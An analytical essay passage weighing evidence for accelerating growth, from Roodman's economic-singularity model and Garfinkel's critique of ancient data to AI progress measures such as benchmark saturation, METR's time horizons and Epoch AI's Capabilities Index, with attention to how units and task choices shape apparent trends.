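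Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, which would break the laws of physics. He thinks the result could mean that output will grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth will destroy something it depends on and the economy will collapse. He concludes more cautiously that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In the United States, output per head has grown at a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

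In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson notes that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of annual growth reaching 30 per cent by 2043, although growth has not increased since 1880. He prefers theories in which new ideas become harder to find, so steady growth requires a growing population. Growth could accelerate in the past because more output led to more people, who had more ideas. That loop weakened once richer families began having fewer children. Davidson's explanation accounts for both the earlier acceleration and its end, which a single rising curve does not.

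Other fits to population or output give a wide range of dates for a singularity. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gives 2052 ± 10 years. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, the date depends on the period used, from around 2100 with data from AD 500 to 1000 to the late twentieth century with data from 1300 to 1950.

### Can the early data tell a curve from a jump?

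In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel examines the evidence for this long acceleration. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued a trend from the previous ten thousand years. He thinks a single transition fits the evidence at least as well.

Garfinkel objects mainly to the data. In an influential 1993 paper on accelerating growth, the economist Michael Kremer used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC that, as far as Garfinkel could tell, came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Output figures for this period are no better. Roodman sets income per person at 400 dollars in 10,000 BC and only slightly higher in the year 1, so nearly all the output growth in between comes from estimated population growth. He also assumes that income per person rose and fell with population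 before 1500. As a result, his series shows it falling slightly after the Black Death, whereas historians think survivors in Europe became richer.

Garfinkel's regression on population data up to 1700 gave a range for *B* of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This includes zero, so the data before industrialisation are consistent with ordinary exponential growth, but also with a fairly strong acceleration.

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was defending the smoother view, gave a calculation whose result depends heavily on the output estimates used. He supposed that the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BC and the year 0, which is far too much, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But he added that if output only doubled between the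 year 0 and 1500, perhaps because the estimate for the year 0 is too low, the same reasoning gives about a hundredfold growth in the earlier period, which is much more plausible. Roodman quotes an error margin of 75 per cent either way for population in the year 1.

Roodman tested for errors by raising or lowering all his figures, changing the oldest ones most. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This is a good answer to the worry that ancient output was generally higher or lower than he assumed, but it doesn't address uneven errors. If the figure for one date is too high and the next too low, for example, the error could hide a jump or create a false one.

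In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman said that *B* doesn't have to equal 1, its value in Kremer's theory, because any value above zero leads to a singularity. But he accepted that growth may have come in bursts. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 per cent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He added that growth in bursts could still produce an explosive forecast, because Hanson's modes could follow each other ever faster. Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on the smooth account of growth in his own essays, called it a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" in *A note on historical economic growth*.

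Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the data. A forecast would rest on thousands of years of growth if growth followed a smooth curve, but on only two or three events if it came in bursts, and nobody can reliably tell which happened. However, his objection doesn't cast doubt on the acceleration of recent centuries, for which the evidence is much better.

### What each unit leaves to judgement

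| Measure | What makes unlike technologies comparable | Where somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption time | Each must reach the same share of people | When the technology began, and whether its networks are part of it |
| Labour price of light | Each must produce the same amount of light | Which task to follow |
| World output | Prices give each product a weight | How to value new products and fill gaps in early records |

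These choices can greatly change the result. The labour price of light fell 45,000-fold between 1800 and 1992, while US output per head, growing at 1.7 per cent a year, rises about 29-fold in two centuries. If official statistics undervalue other improved products as they undervalued light, output has grown more than they show. DeLong tried to allow for this by adding a further fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000. Roodman left the adjustment out because products had also become better and more varied between 800 and 1800, by an amount he could not measure. Correcting only the modern figures would therefore have created some of the acceleration he was looking for.

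Prices are also a poor measure of how much an invention changed people's lives. A cheap vaccine can save millions of people yet add less to output than a fashion for expensive watches. Output can also grow without new technology. Garfinkel thinks much of the growth in farm output before the industrial era came from clearing land and spreading existing crops.

All these units work best when an invention does an old job better. But an invention usually gets onto a list of milestones because it did something nothing before it could do, so there is no earlier equivalent whose price can be compared with its own.

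## Comparing achievements in artificial intelligence

The long timelines include artificial intelligence as one milestone at most. People who follow the field also list achievements within it, and these lists have the same problems even though they cover decades instead of billions of years.

A short list might have three entries. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. In 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The intervals of 19 and 9 years look like acceleration, but the list omits IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of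 many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods in 2020.

| Achievements on the list | Intervals in years |
|---|---|
| Chess, Go, Olympiad | 19, 9 |
| Chess, *Jeopardy!*, Go, Olympiad | 14, 5, 9 |
| Chess, Go, proteins, Olympiad | 19, 4, 5 |
| Chess, *Jeopardy!*, Go, proteins, Olympiad | 14, 5, 4, 5 |

Only the first row shrinks at every step. One could defend it by arguing that Watson and AlphaFold should be left out, because Watson owed part of its win to its speed on the buzzer and AlphaFold had no human champion to beat. But it would be just as reasonable to keep both.

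The entries also differ in scope. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models that solved the Olympiad problems could also write programs and translate.

Even a complete list of equally broad achievements would leave a further problem, because the intervals depend on how much harder each task is than the one before:

interval = difference in difficulty ÷ rate of improvement

If Go were 19 units harder than chess, and the Olympiad 9 units harder than Go, programs improving by a steady one unit a year would produce the observed gaps of 19 and 9 years. To tell whether progress sped up or the second step was just smaller, we need a measure of difficulty that isn't derived from the dates.

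### How quickly systems beat benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers call it saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Many people say benchmarks are becoming saturated faster and faster.

*Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021) contains a well-known chart supporting this claim. According to Facebook AI's announcement of its Dynabench project, systems took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six years on the photographs of ImageNet, and about one year on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

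The times that programs took to match human scores on these benchmarks cover very different amounts of improvement. When MNIST came out in 1998, the best programs already read more than 99 per cent of the digits correctly, so the next 18 years brought an improvement of only a fraction of a percentage point. GLUE started with a much larger gap between programs and humans, but BERT, a far better kind of language model, arrived within months. The Dynabench chart hides this difference because it sets the first score on every benchmark to minus one and the human score to zero.

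A list of beaten benchmarks also leaves out those that nobody has beaten yet. Suppose researchers release ten benchmarks every year, and systems always beat the first after one year, the second after two, and so on up to ten. This is what someone would find at the end of 2026 by looking only at the beaten ones:

| Released at the end of | Beaten so far | Average years until beaten |
|---|---|---|
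| 2016 | 10 of 10 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 5 of 10 | 3 |
| 2024 | 2 of 10 | 1.5 |

The average falls by almost three quarters even though nothing has sped up. Estimates of how long recent technologies take to reach new countries have the same limitation.

Scores don't always rise steadily, either. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) distinguishes between continuous growth (as on ImageNet), stagnation, and stagnation followed by a burst. In the last case, saturation takes a long time even though most of the progress comes at the end.

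*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 benchmarks and finds that older ones are more saturated on average, while those with larger test sets are less saturated. More widely cited benchmarks are also more saturated, but after adjusting for age, the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. These results are consistent with models simply improving over time. Testing whether newer benchmarks saturate faster would require comparing old and new ones at the same age and with similar starting scores.

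Changes to a test make achievements harder to compare. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent.

If researchers corrected faulty problems in such a set, scores from before and after would not be strictly comparable, because a model loses marks for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. But corrections alone could explain little of a rise from 5 per cent to, say, 90. Even if 40 per cent of the original problems had been impossible to score on, a model that scored 5 per cent overall would have scored only about 8 per cent on the rest.

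ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Scores on such a test depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it sees. A model could saturate a benchmark with one harness and fall well short with another, so the time to saturation would depend on which harness people accept.

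A starting score near zero adds to the uncertainty, because two models can both score zero even if one is close to solving its first environment and the other is far from it. The date a model reaches a given score also doesn't show how much work went into it. A company that trains its models on similar puzzles will probably reach that score sooner than one that doesn't.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes humans to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. Each AI system receives a 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

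METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years' experience on average and get the same instructions as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the completion times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Each AI system then attempts every task, usually six times, and a program scores the results.

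Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log(human time)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, *a* measures the system's ability, and *b* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose that for one system each doubling of task length halves the odds:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
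|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This system's 50 per cent horizon is two hours and its 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long they take the system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

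METR estimated at first that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks that take people that long. Its success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon has a big advantage over Modis's measure of complexity, which he calculated from the dates of his milestones. METR uses release dates only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them, so the estimates could have shown no trend.

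### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks, and the doubling time depends strongly on the year in which the trend starts:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
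| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row for the new tasks still relies on old estimates for models from before 2023. The last column follows from the doubling times. An eight-hour horizon would grow to 29 hours in a year on the slowest trend and to about 139 hours on the fastest.

The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 suggest that progress sped up, but they are based on fewer models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR's first hint of faster growth in 2024 came from only six data points. In 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. That comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it can't show whether later models still follow a single exponential.

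Measured growth also depends on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The measured growth between the two models therefore rose from 16-fold to 59-fold. METR acknowledges that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, but it considers them an improvement overall.

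Errors in the human times are less of a problem for the trend. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double, but the ratios between them would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed human attempts and for times based on only a few people, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. An error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. This is a good defence of the trend, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks would look too short, and the doubling time would be wrong as well.

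The scale is least reliable at the top. METR's January set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even the January estimate of 320 minutes for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate falls to 50 per cent.

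### Whether equal human time means equal scope

Toby Ord, a philosopher, sees the time tasks take people as a common measure for very different tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he takes METR's clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. But he points out that some tasks that take people very little time, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for AI, while AI can quickly do others that would take people extremely long.

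Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well the time a task takes humans matches its difficulty for AI. They estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with the human times. The two match well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

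Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's ability on a suitable scale, without converting it to minutes, they got almost the same chart as METR. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, which smooths over the flat stretch. Its chart may therefore be a better guide to ability than to the exact length of task a system can do. They warn, though, that another flat or steep stretch could appear among tasks longer than a day, and METR would need many more long tasks to find it.

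In some other fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian mention two earlier results of this kind, one by METR on understanding videos and one by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A two-hour horizon in programming is therefore no evidence of a two-hour horizon in other work, such as managing a building site.

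Even within programming, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and can be scored by a program, whereas real work often depends on other people and on goals that nobody has fully specified. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people often share the chart with the message that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects that reading. It compares its tasks to work for a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it reports that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

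In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the difference between benchmark results and performance in real research is large and growing. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the research tasks AI could complete were much shorter than the benchmark trend implied. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four or five months is a short period for judging a trend, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But the comparison casts serious doubt on using the chart to estimate the length of real projects that AI can complete.

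Another difficulty is how to count a long job made up of short ones. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A truly long task cannot easily be split, such as repairing a complex system where each fix reveals a new fault. This sensible rule avoids the most obvious way to inflate a horizon, but somebody still has to judge which jobs can be split, just as anyone compiling a timeline has to decide whether the telephone and radio are one milestone or two.

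A longer horizon can also come from making fewer mistakes. Ord explores a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Similarly, if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing falls to half after 69 steps. If failures become ten times rarer, it falls to half after 693 steps. The horizon grows tenfold even if the system is no better at planning a project or choosing its aim. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the observed growth in horizons to greater reliability and to better error recovery, logical reasoning and tool use.

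METR has since tried to cover more of this missing work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new assessment, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

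### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses benchmark scores, rather than the time people take, to estimate how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's June 2026 overview lists 41 benchmarks in the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying method.

The method is item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

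score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. A larger *α* makes the score rise more steeply as capability increases.

Shared results link the benchmarks. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and three models have these scores:

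| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 50% |

Model A's capability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark. By the formula, B is 10 points above the easy benchmark and 10 points below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 20 points more difficult. Model C's capability equals the difficulty of the hard benchmark, which puts C 20 points above A although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. With real data, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with their uncertainty. The estimates don't use release dates or computing power, so the index, like METR's horizons, has no trend built in.

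The slopes also help explain why models master some benchmarks faster than others. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, an earlier set of puzzles in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. It estimates a difficulty of 145.4 for both. The last row of the table assumes that the best models gain 15 points a year.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
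| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |
| Years needed | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Models improving at a steady pace would take more than twice as long to get through WeirdML as ARC-AGI. If researchers had released a benchmark like WeirdML first and one like ARC-AGI later, people could easily have mistaken the shorter time on the second for acceleration.

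### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI's scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have chosen two other numbers. The 15 per cent difference between these scores therefore does not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable.

Differences in score do have a meaning within the formula. Ten extra points multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the logistic curve, which treats a rise from 50 to 73 per cent on a benchmark as equal to one from 73 to 88 per cent. Another S-shaped curve would space the models somewhat differently. The index also does not measure how useful a point is. A specialised model can score low and still excel in its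 own field, and developers can tune their models to the benchmarks.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, 90 per cent faster than in the two years before. Its September 2026 data showed a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a 15-point rise corresponds to three doublings, which makes the horizon eight times as long. Progress that is linear in points is therefore exponential in hours, so whether it is called steady or explosive depends partly on the unit.

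Both measures show a change of pace in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that METR's horizon began to grow 40 per cent faster in October of that year. This agreement is better evidence than either measure alone, but both measures share the weakness of relying heavily on tasks that a program can check. Companies can train models on such tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards each correct answer. Epoch AI concedes that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

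A further acceleration may have followed. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, and it published a report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on Anthropic's benchmark index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate was that the pace had about doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

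METR cautioned that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with its public data.

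The result also depends on which models the comparison includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Unreleased models are relevant evidence, since a company makes progress before it releases a product. But the comparison is fair only if it dates every model in the same way. If it used release dates for the older models and the dates when Anthropic finished the newest ones, it would leave out several months of waiting at the end of the trend, and progress would look faster than it was.
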